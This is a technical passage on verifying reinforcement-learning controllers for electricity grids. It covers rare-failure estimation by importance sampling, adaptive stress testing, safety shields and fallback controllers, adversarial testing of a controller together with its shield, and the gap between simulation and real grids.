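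Suppose 1% of days are stormy, and the controller fails on 4% of stormy days and never on other days. The true failure rate is 0.01 × 0.04 = 0.0004 per day. A test of 1,000 days drawn at random has a 67% chance of showing no failures. If the tester instead draws stormy days half the time, about 500 of the 1,000 runs are stormy and about 20 fail. Each stormy day has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, so the estimate is 20 × 0.02/1,000 = 0.0004. The standard error is about 22% of the estimate, and random drawing would need about 51,000 runs to match that.

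Corso and colleagues show that the ideal sampling distribution q draws only scenarios in which the controller fails, in proportion to their true probabilities. Constructing it would require already knowing the failure probability, so practical methods approximate it. The cross-entropy method draws a batch of scenarios, shifts q towards those in which the controller failed or came close to failing, and repeats. *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (2026) addresses slow simulators, where a faster approximation can guide the choice of q.

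Importance sampling is harder for long runs, because a run's weight is the product of the weights of all its random draws. Over a day of 288 steps, a weight of 0.95 per step multiplies to 0.0000004, and a weight of 1.05 multiplies to 1.3 million, so a single run can dominate the estimate. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) finds that existing methods don't scale to long sequences of decisions in large systems, and proposes a sampling distribution that depends on the system's current state. A simpler precaution is to change the probabilities of only a few draws, such as the day's weather and the hour of the outage.

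### When the estimate comes out far too low

A poor choice of q can hide most of the failures. Suppose the controller in the example also fails on 40% of hot, windless days, which make up 0.5% of all days. The true failure rate is now 0.0004 + 0.002 = 0.0024. A tester who thinks only storms are dangerous draws stormy days 99% of the time. Only about 10 of the 1,000 runs are not stormy, and the chance that they include a failure on a hot, windless day is only 2%.

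In the other 98% of tests, there are about 40 failures, all in storms, and the estimate is about 0.0004, one-sixth of the true rate. The calculated standard error is about 16% of the estimate, so the result looks precise. In the remaining 2% of tests, one failure with a weight of 99 raises the estimate to about 0.1, roughly 40 times the true rate. The method is unbiased only in the sense that the average over many repeated tests would be right.

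Corso and colleagues list large weights and a small effective sample size as warning signs. The usual formula for the effective sample size is the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of their squares. In the example it is about 10, although the tester ran 1,000 days. The tester has to calculate it over all runs, because the failures have equal weights and calculating it over them alone would not reveal the problem.

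This check doesn't work if the tester draws only stormy days, because every weight is then 0.01 and the effective sample size is the full 1,000. But the weights should average about 1, so an average of 0.01 shows that the test covered only 1% of real days.

Defensive sampling, which *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) uses for language models, limits the damage by mixing the true distribution into q. If half the draws come from the true distribution, no weight can exceed 2. In the example, the chance of missing the hot-day failures falls from 98% to about 36%, and more runs reduce it further.

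Methods that adjust q automatically can overlook a region of failure, just as a person can. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) includes a test problem with three separate failure regions. The researchers measured the true failure probability with 100 million random samples. One of the methods they compared never found the third region and gave a biased estimate. Their method uses a distribution that draws extreme values more often, which makes it less likely to overlook a region.

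### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely path to a failure. In *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020), a reinforcement-learning opponent picks the disturbances, as in the earlier outage tests, but the simulator also returns the likelihood of each one. In the version Corso and colleagues describe, the opponent receives the logarithm of each disturbance's probability as a reward, plus a penalty if the run ends without a failure. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so among the paths that end in failure, the one with the highest total reward is the most likely.

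Suppose two lines each fail independently on one day in 1,000, and losing both causes a blackout. That path has a probability of one in a million and a total reward of −13.8. Suppose losing one line also causes a blackout when the demand forecast is badly wrong, which happens on one day in 50. This second path has a probability of 1 in 50,000 and a total reward of −10.8. Adaptive stress testing favours the second path, which is the one to fix first because it is 20 times as likely. An opponent rewarded only for damage would have no reason to prefer either path.

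The 2018 paper *Adaptive Stress Testing* applied the method of the same name to a prototype of ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. The researchers found several categories of near mid-air collisions, and their results contributed to the system's certification case. They also searched for cases in which ACAS X did worse than the existing system, TCAS. A grid tester could similarly search for likely disturbances that the grid survives under the operator's current rules but not under the learned controller.

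A controller's failure rate is the combined probability of all its failure paths, so it can be much higher than the probability of the most likely path. For example, a controller might have one failure path with a probability of 1 in 50,000 and 10,000 others with a probability of 1 in a million each. The less likely paths would make up almost all of its 1% failure rate. Adaptive stress testing can still help with the estimate, because the paths it finds show where importance sampling should draw more often.

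### Learning from weaker versions of the controller

Dangerous scenarios are hard to identify if the controller almost never fails. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, got around this by using versions of the controller saved earlier in training, which fail more often. They trained a neural network on these earlier failures to predict the probability of failure from the starting conditions. This method needed no extra runs, because the training records already contained the data.

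To find a failure, the researchers drew 1,000 or 10,000 starting conditions, ran only the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until a run failed. To estimate the failure rate, they used importance sampling, drawing each starting condition in proportion to its true probability times the square root of its predicted risk. For example, if two equally likely starting conditions had predicted risks of 4% and 0.04%, they would draw the first 10 times as often as the second, rather than 100 times. The square root minimises the variance of the estimate when the same starting conditions can lead to either success or failure.

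They tested this on a simulated racing car, which failed if it hit a wall, and a simulated humanoid, which failed if it fell. The table gives the number of runs. The search figures are medians over five controllers, and the estimates had to be within a factor of three of the true rate with 95% confidence.

| Task | Random runs | Guided runs |
|---|---|---|
| Find one failure, car | 1,000 | 5 |
| Find one failure, humanoid | 110,000 | 33 |
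| Estimate the rate, car | 11,000 | 750 |
| Estimate the rate, humanoid | 510,000 | 15,000 |

The gain is much larger for finding a failure than for estimating the failure rate, because a search can stop at the first failure, while an estimate has to include every kind of failure. Random testing of the humanoid would have been misleading, because even 300,000 runs, more than its training used, would have had a more than 5% chance of showing no failure.

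Uesato and colleagues also compared 50 versions of the humanoid controller. With random testing, 36 of them never failed, so a tester would have had no basis for choosing among them. Choosing by the guided estimates gave a version more than three times as reliable as the average choice under random testing. Reliability did not rise steadily during training, so the last version was not necessarily the best. A grid tester should ask the developer for several saved versions as well as the final one.

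The method relies on the weaker versions failing in similar ways to the final one. This can be a poor assumption for a controller that exploits its reward, because behaviour can change abruptly as a neural network grows, as Pan and colleagues found. If the predictor gives some dangerous conditions too low a risk, the method will often underestimate the failure rate, as Uesato and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest also running random tests, and using the estimate from those if they produce at least several failures. This at most doubles the number of runs.

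A first step that takes less computation is to rerun the scenarios in which the controller failed during training. For the humanoid, this typically found a failure in about 10,000 runs instead of 110,000. But it found none for one of the five controllers, because that controller had learned to handle those scenarios without becoming safe in others.

### Estimates for power grids

Grid researchers have used importance sampling for years. Owen, Maximov and Chertkov (2017), in *Importance sampling the union of rare events*, estimated the probability that at least one of many limits on a grid is exceeded. Their method picks one limit at random, with likelier violations picked more often, then draws a grid state in which that limit is exceeded. It counts how many limits that state exceeds in total, S, and estimates the probability as

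(sum of the separate violation probabilities) × (average of 1/S).

Suppose two lines each have a 0.1% chance of overloading, and both are overloaded in half of the sampled states while only one is in the other half. The two chances add up to 0.2%, and the average of 1/S, where S is the number of overloaded lines in a sampled state, is 0.75. Multiplying these gives a 0.15% chance of at least one overload. In one case with 5,772 limits, Owen and colleagues estimated a probability below 10⁻²² to within about 0.24% with only 10,000 samples. The method requires a model in which the separate probabilities are easy to calculate, and they aren't for a learned controller that reacts over many steps. A probability as small as 10⁻²² is also believable only if the model leaves out no other cause of failure.

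More recent work uses the most likely failure to estimate the failure rate. *Real-Time Dynamic N-1 Screening* (2026) reviews methods that find the most probable path to a blackout and concentrate importance sampling around it. *Rare-Event Simulation for Distribution Networks* (2017) notes that its importance-sampling method could be modified to estimate the probability of a cascade under a particular control policy, which is close to what someone testing a controller needs.

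Iyanda and Arief avoid the danger of a bad sampling distribution by drawing days with their true probabilities. They use the temperature, the load forecast and a storm flag as inputs to a classifier that predicts whether a feeder, a line that supplies part of a city, will overload. The classifier takes so little computation that they can measure its average alarm rate on a very large number of days. If the simulated sample has a higher alarm rate than this average, it probably also contains too many overloads, so the method lowers the estimate accordingly.

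Their best classifier cut the number of runs by a factor of 2.5 to 2.8. The gain is modest, but a bad classifier wastes effort and doesn't hide failures. With only about two overloads in the sample, the correction can make the estimate worse, so they recommend waiting for at least twenty before applying it.

They also show why a tester should report an upper confidence limit. In a case study of 11 feeders in Surabaya, Indonesia, they simulated 10,000 days per feeder and sized each feeder to meet the one-day-in-ten-years standard. When they used the plain estimate, 46% of the feeders exceeded the permitted outage rate, compared with 24% when they used the 95% upper limit. That is still well above the 5% expected with a 95% limit, probably because a feeder that meets the standard has fewer than three outages in 10,000 days, too few for the usual formula for the limit.

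### Runs that are not independent

All these calculations assume that the runs are independent, but runs cut from the same weather year are not. Suppose a controller fails only in winters with a long drought, which occur one year in five. A tester who cuts one simulated year into 52 weeks has an 80% chance of picking a year without a drought, in which case all 52 weeks pass. The formula for clean runs then gives an upper bound of 5.6% on the failure rate per week, even though the tester has observed only one winter.

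A safer calculation counts each year as one run. One clean year gives an upper bound of 95% on the share of years that contain a failure, which is almost no information, and ten clean years give 26%. Repeating scenarios with new random seeds does not solve the problem. Lehna and colleagues ran 24 scenarios with 30 seeds each, for a total of 720 runs. With no failures in such a test, the bound would be 0.4% if all the runs were independent and 12% if the seeds made no difference. The correct bound would lie between these, so a report should state the number of separate weather periods along with the number of runs.

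### Scenario probabilities are guesses

The estimated rate is also only as accurate as the probabilities in the model. Suppose again that two lines each fail on one day in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both lines fail together on one day in a million. If instead the lines fail only in storms, and storms occur on 1% of days, each line fails on 10% of stormy days. Assuming the failures are independent within a storm, both lines fail together on 1% of stormy days, or one day in 10,000. The double outage is then a hundred times more likely, even though each line's own failure rate is the same.

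The same problem affects extreme demand. In the Surabaya study, Iyanda and Arief compared two models of daily peak load that both matched each feeder's recorded reliability. For feeders sized with the first model, a normal distribution, the second predicted three to seven times the permitted outage rate. The second model's extreme loads are also an assumption, and the study leaves out storms that hit several feeders at once. The study therefore shows how much the estimated outage rate depends on the choice of model, but not which model is right.

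With importance sampling, the tester can check this dependence without new runs by changing p(x) and recalculating the weights. In the example with storms on 1% of days, raising the storm probability to 2% doubles the estimated failure rate from 0.0004 to 0.0008. The tester should report the rate for a range of plausible probabilities. If the probabilities are too uncertain to give a range, Corso and colleagues suggest measuring how evenly the tests cover the possible disturbances, which reveals gaps in the testing but does not estimate the failure rate.

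Gaming by market participants has no fixed probability, so the tester should assume that participants use a profitable strategy every time the conditions allow.

### Changes after the test

A failure rate applies to one version of the controller on one version of the grid. If a line is added, a power station closes or the controller is retrained, the old estimate is no longer valid and the count of runs without a failure restarts from zero. If the controller keeps learning in use, this happens with every update.

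Repeating the test in simulation takes about 2.4 hours for 2,995 day-long runs, at a hundredth of a second per step. But if the developer used failures from the first test to repair the controller, the second test needs new scenarios. Changes that no one reports to the tester are harder to deal with. For example, the owner of a solar park might alter the voltage at which the park disconnects, and the company would go on treating the old failure rate as current.

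## Deciding whether extra safeguards are needed

The tests produce a list of failures, some with an estimated rate. Almost every controller will fail some tests, so the operator must decide which failures to tolerate, which to repair and which to guard against. Classifying the failures first helps, because a simulator bug needs a different response from a controller that switches the wrong line every windy night.

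### Classifying each failure

The tester first checks that the failure is reproducible by rerunning the simulator with the saved grid state and random seed, which should repeat the run exactly. The tester then varies the run slightly, for example by changing each load by up to 1% or moving the outage by ten minutes. If 90 of 100 variations end in a blackout, the controller has a broad weakness. If only one does, natural conditions will seldom trigger the failure, but a market participant who can choose the conditions might trigger it.

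The engineer next checks whether the failure could happen on the real grid. This involves judging whether the loads, weather and outages could occur together, and rerunning the case in a second simulator to rule out a bug in the first. A lack of precedents is a poor reason to dismiss a failure, since the Iberian blackout was the first in Europe caused by overvoltage.

To judge severity, the tester records how many megawatts customers lost and for how long, then runs the same scenario under the operator's current rules. If customers lose 300 MW with the controller and nothing under the current rules, the controller is at fault. If they lose 300 MW in both runs, the weakness may be in the grid itself, and a safeguard around the controller may not remove it.

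Finally, existing protection may stop the failure before customers lose power. Protective relays don't guarantee this, because they disconnect an overloaded line before heat damages it, but the disconnection can start a cascade. Operators are often too slow to help. Marot and colleagues designed the 2021 competition around an ideal warning time of 35 minutes, enough for an operator to study the problem, but the simulator disconnects an overloaded line after about 15 minutes.

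### Choosing a response

The table gives an invented example for each of the five possible responses.

| Failure found in simulation | Response |
|---|---|
| One line reaches 102% of its limit for five minutes on hot afternoons, and no customer loses power | Accept and record it |
| Blackouts follow the loss of one line that was never out in training | Retrain with that outage, then repeat the tests |
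| Blackouts occur only when two lines into the same city are out for maintenance | Switch the controller off during such maintenance |
| Failures follow 5% of outages, with no obvious pattern | Add a safeguard |
| Blackouts follow common outages that the current rules handle, and return in new forms after retraining | Do not deploy |

The rates of accepted failures add up. Five kinds of failure that each occur 0.02 times a year together occur 0.1 times a year, which may be more than the operator would accept from any one of them.

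Retraining suits failures with a clear cause, but it produces a new controller to which the old test results no longer apply. It also may not fix the problem. After the KAIST controller was adversarially retrained, the grid it ran still blacked out in under 28 hours against a trained opponent.

Restricting the operating range works only if operators can recognise the dangerous conditions beforehand. They know when maintenance is scheduled, but they would not notice an unusual mix of active and reactive demand across a hundred buses. The restriction also takes the controller out of service when the grid is under strain, which may be when the controller is most useful.

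A safeguard makes sense when failures are scattered but a check can recognise a bad action once the controller proposes it. If no response reduces the risk enough, or if a simple rule does almost as well as the controller, the operator should keep the existing method.

### Limits on actions

Fixed limits are the simplest safeguard. The operator might cap redispatch at 50 MW per step or allow switching at only one substation at a time. These rules need almost no computation, and an engineer can check them by reading them. But they also block good actions. If clearing an overload takes 80 MW of redispatch, a 50 MW cap forces the controller to spread the redispatch over two steps, and the line stays overloaded for another five minutes.

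For continuous quantities, the safeguard can replace an unsafe action with the closest safe one. If the controller requests 80 MW and only 60 MW is safe, the safeguard gives 60 MW. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) call this action projection and found it to be the most popular safety method in the power-system work they reviewed. Projection requires a model of the grid because it solves an optimisation problem at every step.

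### Shields that simulate first

A shield runs each proposed action in a simulator and blocks it if the result breaks a limit. Its designer has to decide what triggers it and what action replaces a blocked one, and both decisions are difficult. Doing nothing is a natural replacement on a healthy grid, but it won't relieve a line that is already overloaded.

The shield also has to simulate far enough ahead. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes states that are within the limits from a smaller set of states in which some action can still keep the system within them. Suppose a line is at 99% of its limit, its flow is rising by two percentage points per step, and no available action can reduce it. The grid is within its limits, but an overload is unavoidable. A shield that simulates only one step ahead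 would have allowed the action that led there. Simulating further ahead takes more computing time and depends on forecasts of demand and weather.

For small problems, the designer can calculate the risks in advance. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this for simple worlds made of tiles. It computes the risk of every action in every state, including states with an adversary that behaves as badly as possible, and blocks actions whose risk exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 0.01 or 0.001. A power grid has far too many states for this. A grid with 59 lines, each in or out of service, has 2⁵⁹ (about 6 × 10¹⁷) combinations before counting loads and generators.

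### Fallback controllers

Another option, called a simplex architecture, is to hand control to a simpler controller when the learned one is about to cause a violation. Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, built one for a solar inverter in a simulated microgrid, a small local grid that can run on its own. The voltage had to stay within 3% of its nominal value. The fallback was a droop controller, a standard design that adjusts voltage and frequency in proportion to power imbalances.

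The switch relies on a barrier certificate, a function h of the grid's state that is negative in every unsafe state. A proof shows that once h is positive, the fallback can keep it from becoming negative. Before each action, the program predicts h one step ahead and subtracts the largest possible prediction error. If the result is zero or less, the fallback takes over. For example, if the predicted value is 0.04 and the error could be as large as 0.05, the true value could be −0.01, so the program switches. A separate condition covers states near the edge of the range where the error bound is valid.

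To check that the switch was not overcautious, Damare and colleagues used a dummy controller that kept raising the voltage. The fallback took over about three 3.2-millisecond steps before the violation would have happened. They then searched 100,000 starting states in each of three versions of the microgrid for inputs that would make the learned controller fail. They found 19 in all, and the fallback prevented every violation.

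Control is slower while the fallback is active. In one version of the microgrid, the fallback took an average of 102 milliseconds to bring the voltage close to its target, compared with 68 for the learned controller. But the fallback seldom had to act, and it handed control back after 7 to 19 steps on average, depending on the settings. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) write in *Neural Simplex Architecture* that the fallback in the traditional design stays in control permanently, so one false alarm ends the benefit of the learned controller.

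This proof assumes an accurate model without noise. Proving that a fallback is safe on a large grid with changing topology would be much harder. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks at run time can replace the advance proof, and demonstrates this on groups of robots and aircraft. A grid operator could then use an optimiser as the fallback, but the checks would also rely on a model.

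### Approval by an operator

The two best entries in the 2021 competition averaged 23.5 and 26.5 actions a week, or three to four a day. Approving every action looks manageable at that rate, but harder after outages, when the actions come in bursts.

The alarms in that competition would have given an operator little time to study them. Between them, the two entries had seven failures without a valid warning, and in six of these the last alarm came ten minutes before the blackout. Marot and colleagues say that late alarms often followed the loss of a high-voltage line.

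It is also hard to pick out the decisions that deserve an operator's attention. Marot and colleagues tested a simple alarm rule that looked for overloads on a grid with a line out, then improved it by simulating likely outages in advance. Across 24 scenarios, this raised the number of successful alarms from 14 to 21 for a controller that did nothing, but only from 10 to 13 for one that searched for good actions, because the rule could not predict which problems the controller would solve by itself. Too many requests use up the operator's attention, while too few leave the operator unaware of the grid's condition when something goes wrong.

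Researchers have tried to reduce this burden by training a program to imitate a person who blocks dangerous actions. Yu and colleagues report that collecting enough human decisions to train the program could take more than a year in complex environments.

### Changed market rules and monitoring

The operator can deter gaming by removing the profit. In the earlier example of inc-dec gaming, the plant kept €20 per MWh because it paid back only €30 of its €50 market revenue. If the rules required it to pay back the full €60 that it saved by not running, it would lose €10 per MWh. The operator would then have to verify every participant's costs, and those of a factory that shifts its production are difficult to verify. Participants who earn nothing extra from redispatch might also offer less of it.

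The operator can also keep the existing rules and monitor for suspicious patterns, such as a plant that often sells power behind a bottleneck and rarely delivers it. Monitoring detects gaming only after the harm is done, so it works mainly by deterrence. If gaming earns €2,000 an hour and the operator detects 10% of those hours, the penalty for each detected hour has to exceed €20,000. The operator will also investigate some participants whose behaviour is unusual but honest.

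### What a shield does to the failure rate

Suppose a grid has four relevant outages a year and the controller mishandles 5% of them. The expected number of failures is

4 × 0.05 = 0.2 a year,

or one every five years. The operator tolerates 0.05 a year, one every 20 years, so the controller needs a safeguard. A shield that stops 90% of the failures brings the rate down to 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 a year, which is within the tolerance. Any shield that stops at least 75% would be enough.

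Both percentages are estimates, so the operator should repeat the calculation with the unfavourable ends of their confidence intervals. If the controller might mishandle 8% of outages and the shield might stop only 80% of failures, the rate is 4 × 0.08 × 0.2 = 0.064 a year, and the system no longer passes.

The sum can also be wrong in ways that more test runs would not reveal. For example, the shield may share the controller's wrong model of the grid. Suppose that in another 2% of outages, the controller picks an action that looks safe in the simulator but causes a failure on the real grid, perhaps because a line's true limit is lower than the recorded one. The 5% does not include these cases, because the tests ran in the same simulator. The shield uses that simulator too, so it allows all of these actions. They add 4 × 0.02 = 0.08 failures a year, which brings the total to 0.10, twice the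 tolerance.

*ShieldNN* (2020) gives a mild example from driving. Its filter uses a simplified vehicle model, and the paper attributes a discrepancy in its results to the difference between this model and the vehicle's actual motion. A safety margin helps if the designer knows how large the error can be. If true flows can exceed predicted flows by 5%, the shield has to block any action predicted to load a line above about 95% of its limit (1/1.05), and it will then block more good actions as well. The tester can measure the effect of model error in simulation by changing the grid without updating the shield's model, for example by lowering one line's limit by 10%, and counting how often the shield allows an overload.

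The other problem is that a participant may repeat a failure whenever it is profitable, so the failure's natural rate of occurrence no longer applies. If the conditions for a profitable strategy arise on 100 days a year and the strategy would cause a failure each time, a shield that stops 90% of these failures still leaves ten a year, 200 times the tolerance. A participant who learns which versions of the strategy get past the shield could use only those and cause up to 100 failures a year.

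A shield can even create an opportunity for gaming. If it enforces absolute limits, it can force the operator to buy whatever meets them. The agents in the 2021 reactive-power experiment profited this way. To address gaming, the operator should therefore start with the market rules and test any shield with a profit-seeking agent.

### A 2026 test of a shield on a power grid

Few tests of shields on transmission grids have been published. Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, tested controllers with and without a shield in Grid2Op. The paper compares a "hierarchical" controller, whose upper level proposes an action and whose lower level carries it out, with a single-level "flat" controller. The shield simulates each proposed action one step ahead and, according to the paper's appendix, replaces it with doing nothing if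 any line would exceed 98% of its limit.

The stress test disconnected a line on the 14-bus grid. Each run could last at most 200 steps, and the table shows averages over 20 runs.

| Controller | Steps survived | Highest line loading | Actions blocked per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, no shield | 50.35 | 121% | 0 |
| Flat with shield | 158 | 114% | 23.6 |
| Hierarchical with shield | 200 | 85% | 0.25 |

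The shield tripled the flat controller's survival time, although it blocked about one action in seven. It did not keep the lines within their limits, even though Malik describes safety as something the shield enforces whatever the policy does. The average peak loading was 114%, probably because the outage itself overloads a line and doing nothing leaves it overloaded.

The hierarchical controller did much better, and the shield blocked an average of only 0.25 actions per run. The shield may have contributed very little, but we can't tell how much because the stress test does not include a hierarchical controller without one.

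Malik then ran controllers trained on the 14-bus grid on the larger grid from the 2021 competition, which has 59 lines, without retraining them.

| Controller on the unseen grid | Steps survived | Highest line loading | Actions blocked per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, no shield | 200 | 88% | 0 |
| Shield only | 200 | 91% | 18.8 |
| Hierarchical, no shield | 200 | 98% | 0 |
| Hierarchical with shield | 200 | 87% | 12.4 |

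Every version survived to the end, including those without a shield, so this test was too easy to show that a shield helps on an unfamiliar grid. The flat controller without a shield had almost the same peak loading as the full system. The shield-only version blocked about one action in eleven and still had a higher peak loading than the unshielded flat controller, so the shield restricted its actions without any visible benefit. However, the paper describes this version in one place as a trained controller with a shield and in another as random actions with a shield, and a shield would naturally block random actions more often.

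The limit of 200 steps is a serious weakness because it covers less than 17 hours. In the tests by Zetto and colleagues, a 14-bus grid lasted about 850 steps with no control actions. Malik's flat controller averaged only 164 of 200 steps even without outages, and 188 with the shield. Doing nothing might have beaten both, but the study has no such baseline. The baseline matters because, according to the appendix, the controllers could only do nothing or disconnect a single line, and couldn't reconnect lines or redispatch generators.

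The shield also had an unusually good model because it used the simulator's own. The paper acknowledges that a real grid would need a fast and reliable substitute. It doesn't explain how a network trained to choose among the smaller grid's lines could choose among all 59 on the larger one. The paper is a single-author preprint that still contains a drafting note about replacing its figures. The stress test is useful evidence that a simple shield can delay blackouts. However, 20 completed runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to 14% per run, which is far too high for the decision in the worked example.

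### Why the controller and safeguard need a joint test

A controller and a shield can fail in combination even if each works on its own. Suppose the controller can fix an overloaded line in two moves. The first briefly raises another line to 103% of its limit, and the second brings both lines back within their limits. The shield blocks the first move and takes no action in its place. At the next step the grid is much the same, so the controller proposes the same move and the shield blocks it again. After a few steps the overloaded line disconnects, which the controller would have prevented without the shield.

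For a joint test, the tester freezes the controller and the shield and trains an opponent against the pair. In the notation of the outage tests, with S for the shield, the opponent looks for

min over θ′ of J(θ, S, θ′),

where J now counts the reward after the shield has changed any actions it rejects. The opponent can then learn to cause loops like the one above, or to lead the grid step by step into a state that no action can rescue. Replaying the failures of the unshielded controller is a useful first check, but it measures protection only against attacks that someone found before the shield existed.

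Xiong, Eappen and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness to Adversarial Attacks in Learning-Enabled Controllers*, compared 20 controllers for simulated robots, vehicles and aircraft with and without extra safeguards. They first searched for small changes of state, such as a robot's slight shift after a bump, that would make each controller fail. They used these failures to train a detector for dangerous states and a second policy that takes over when the detector gives an alarm. Then they repeated the search with both safeguards in place.

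| Simulated system | Earlier failures the shield stopped | Reduction in unsafe states found by a new search |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid robot | 91.9% | 22.9% |
| One-legged robot (trained with PPO) | 97.8% | 28.0% |
| Four-legged robot (trained with A2C) | 82.6% | 66.2% |
| F-16 aircraft | 96.4% | 96.7% |
| Helicopter | 100% | 100% |

The shields stopped at least 82% of the earlier failures for every controller. But in 11 of the 20 cases, a new search of the shielded controller found only 23% to 67% fewer unsafe states than before. The detector had learned from the original controller's failures, and the shielded controller probably failed in other ways. The results varied too widely between systems to predict a grid's behavior from them.

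In the worked example, the 90% reduction might have been measured by replaying old failures. If the shield's true effect were closer to the humanoid's 22.9%, the failure rate would be 0.2 × 0.771, or about 0.15 a year, three times the tolerance. This is only an illustration, because failures found by deliberate search are not a random sample of natural ones. The operator should estimate the natural failure rate using a reduction measured on fresh outages, and use the joint search to see what a determined opponent could do.

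The same caution applies to the microgrid fallback. It prevented all 19 violations that Damare and colleagues found, but they did not repeat the search with the fallback in place. Their proof covers the combined system as long as the model is right, so a search of that system should concentrate on errors in the model.

### Building safety into training

Developers can also try to make the controller safe in itself. In safe reinforcement learning, training has to respect a limit on violations as well as raise the reward. A common method, Lagrangian relaxation, maximises

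J_R − λ(J_C − ε),

where J_R is the expected reward, J_C is the expected cost of violations and ε is the permitted cost. Training raises λ while the cost is above ε and lowers it when the cost is below. The developer therefore doesn't have to guess the penalty for a voltage violation, as in an ordinary reward.

The main argument for training a controller with the limits is that it learns to plan around them. It can set aside spare capacity hours before it is needed, whereas a shield steps in at the last moment and may have no good action left. Training this way also avoids the delay of simulating every action.

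Hamilton and colleagues provide some support for this view. They trained 880 controllers to balance a pendulum or dock a spacecraft, with different combinations of penalties and run-time safeguards. Controllers trained with penalties for violations and no safeguard were consistently among the best. They also tried to reproduce earlier studies of safe reinforcement learning, and report that almost all the claimed improvements disappeared under fair comparison. Some studies had given the safe method easier starting conditions or tuned settings only for that method. A tester should check for both problems when a developer presents such results.

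The argument for external checks is that training only encourages safe behaviour. Su and colleagues classify Lagrangian relaxation and penalties as methods that can't guarantee a controller stays within a limit, and projection, shields and safety layers as methods that can if the model they rely on is right. *Reinforcement Learning Meets the Power Grid* (Jin, 2025) lists thermal loading among the quantities for which occasional breaches are acceptable if the long-term average stays safe, but an overload that starts a cascade is unacceptable whatever the average.

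*On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (2022) found that controllers trained to be safe were safe with accurate measurements but became unsafe when an attacker altered their inputs. Adversarial training made them much safer. A developer's claim to have used safe reinforcement learning is therefore no reason to skip any of the earlier tests. Another advantage of an external check is that the operator can keep it when the developer retrains the controller, although the two then need to be tested together again.

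Developers can combine the two by training the controller with its shield in place. In *Learning When to Act* (2026), disabling the run-time safeguard and its penalty made controllers perform worse on three simulated tasks, which the paper attributes partly to the safeguard's influence on training. But the controller may come to depend on the shield. In one of Hamilton and colleagues' docking tasks, controllers trained with a safeguard succeeded in 92% of tests with it on and 34% with it off.

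Penalising the controller each time the shield intervenes should teach it to avoid unsafe actions. Yu and colleagues write that a well-trained controller then no longer needs the shield, but the evidence is mixed. With a penalty, the controller's success rate in the same docking task was 73% with the safeguard and 46% without it. In a three-dimensional version the rates were 89% and 92%, so the controller no longer depended on the safeguard. The penalty was small, and Hamilton and colleagues did not test larger ones. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) proposes phasing out the shield during training by gradually lowering the probability that it is applied, because controllers rely on it too heavily if it is removed suddenly.

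A grid operator that plans to keep the shield on permanently still has to test the controller without it. The shield's simulation can crash or fail to find a solution in time, especially when the grid is already under stress. Suppose the shield is unavailable during 5% of outages, and a controller that relies on it mishandles half of the outages it faces alone. At four outages a year, that adds 4 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.1 failures a year, twice the tolerance in the worked example. The tester should also switch the shield off in the middle of an outage and record whether the controller, or a person, can keep the grid running.

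## Trials outside the simulator and the rules on deployment

All the tests described so far are run in simulation. Viebahn and colleagues point out that nobody can rebuild a transmission grid in a laboratory or take a whole grid out of service to test it. Trials therefore move toward the real grid in stages, and a controller that fails seriously at any stage goes back to its developers.

### What the simulator leaves out

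Most of the simulators in the earlier tests calculate power flows every five minutes, so they miss the first seconds after an action. If a controller opens a line, generators may swing against each other for several seconds and the voltage may dip. If a plant disconnects during the dip and stays disconnected, the grid never reaches the state the simulator predicted.

The L2RPN simulator also simplifies protection relays. It usually disconnects an overloaded line after about 15 minutes, whereas a real relay can act within a fraction of a second. Some relays detect faults from the ratio of voltage to current. A heavy current at low voltage can look like a distant fault to such a relay, so it may disconnect a line that is still below its thermal limit.

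Measurements and commands take time to travel. *Deep-Reinforcement-Learning-Based Adaptive State-Feedback Control for Inter-Area Oscillation Damping with Continuous Eigenvalue Configurations* (2023) gives typical delays of 100 milliseconds over fibre-optic cable and 700 by satellite. Such delays hardly matter to a controller that acts every five minutes, but they can reverse the effect of one that damps oscillations. At 0.63 cycles per second, the frequency of the first Iberian oscillation, a cycle takes 1.6 seconds. A correction that arrives 0.8 seconds late is half a cycle out, so it strengthens the oscillation unless the controller allows for the delay. In the paper's simulations of its learned controller, delays of 350 and 800 milliseconds made no significant difference.

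In most simulated runs the controller acts alone, but in a control room an operator may redispatch a plant to clear an overload while the controller switches a line to clear the same one.

### A second, more detailed simulator

The second simulator could be the grid company's own model. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Implementing Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Grid Voltage Control in Real-World Power Systems*, used the model of ISO New England, which operates the grid in six US states. The model has about 21,000 buses, which they reduced to about 1,200 by merging buses separated only by circuit breakers. They trained a voltage controller on 20 selected outages of one or two components, then tested it on 10 new ones in 5,000 scenarios. It corrected every voltage violation with a single action.

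Despite the paper's title, the whole study ran in simulation. The 5,000 scenarios contain only 10 different outages. If the scenarios were independent, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 0.06%, but if the outage determines the result, the bound is 26%. In the test on the original 20 outages, some outages removed the violation before the controller acted, so a do-nothing baseline would help show how many of the new scenarios needed a controller.

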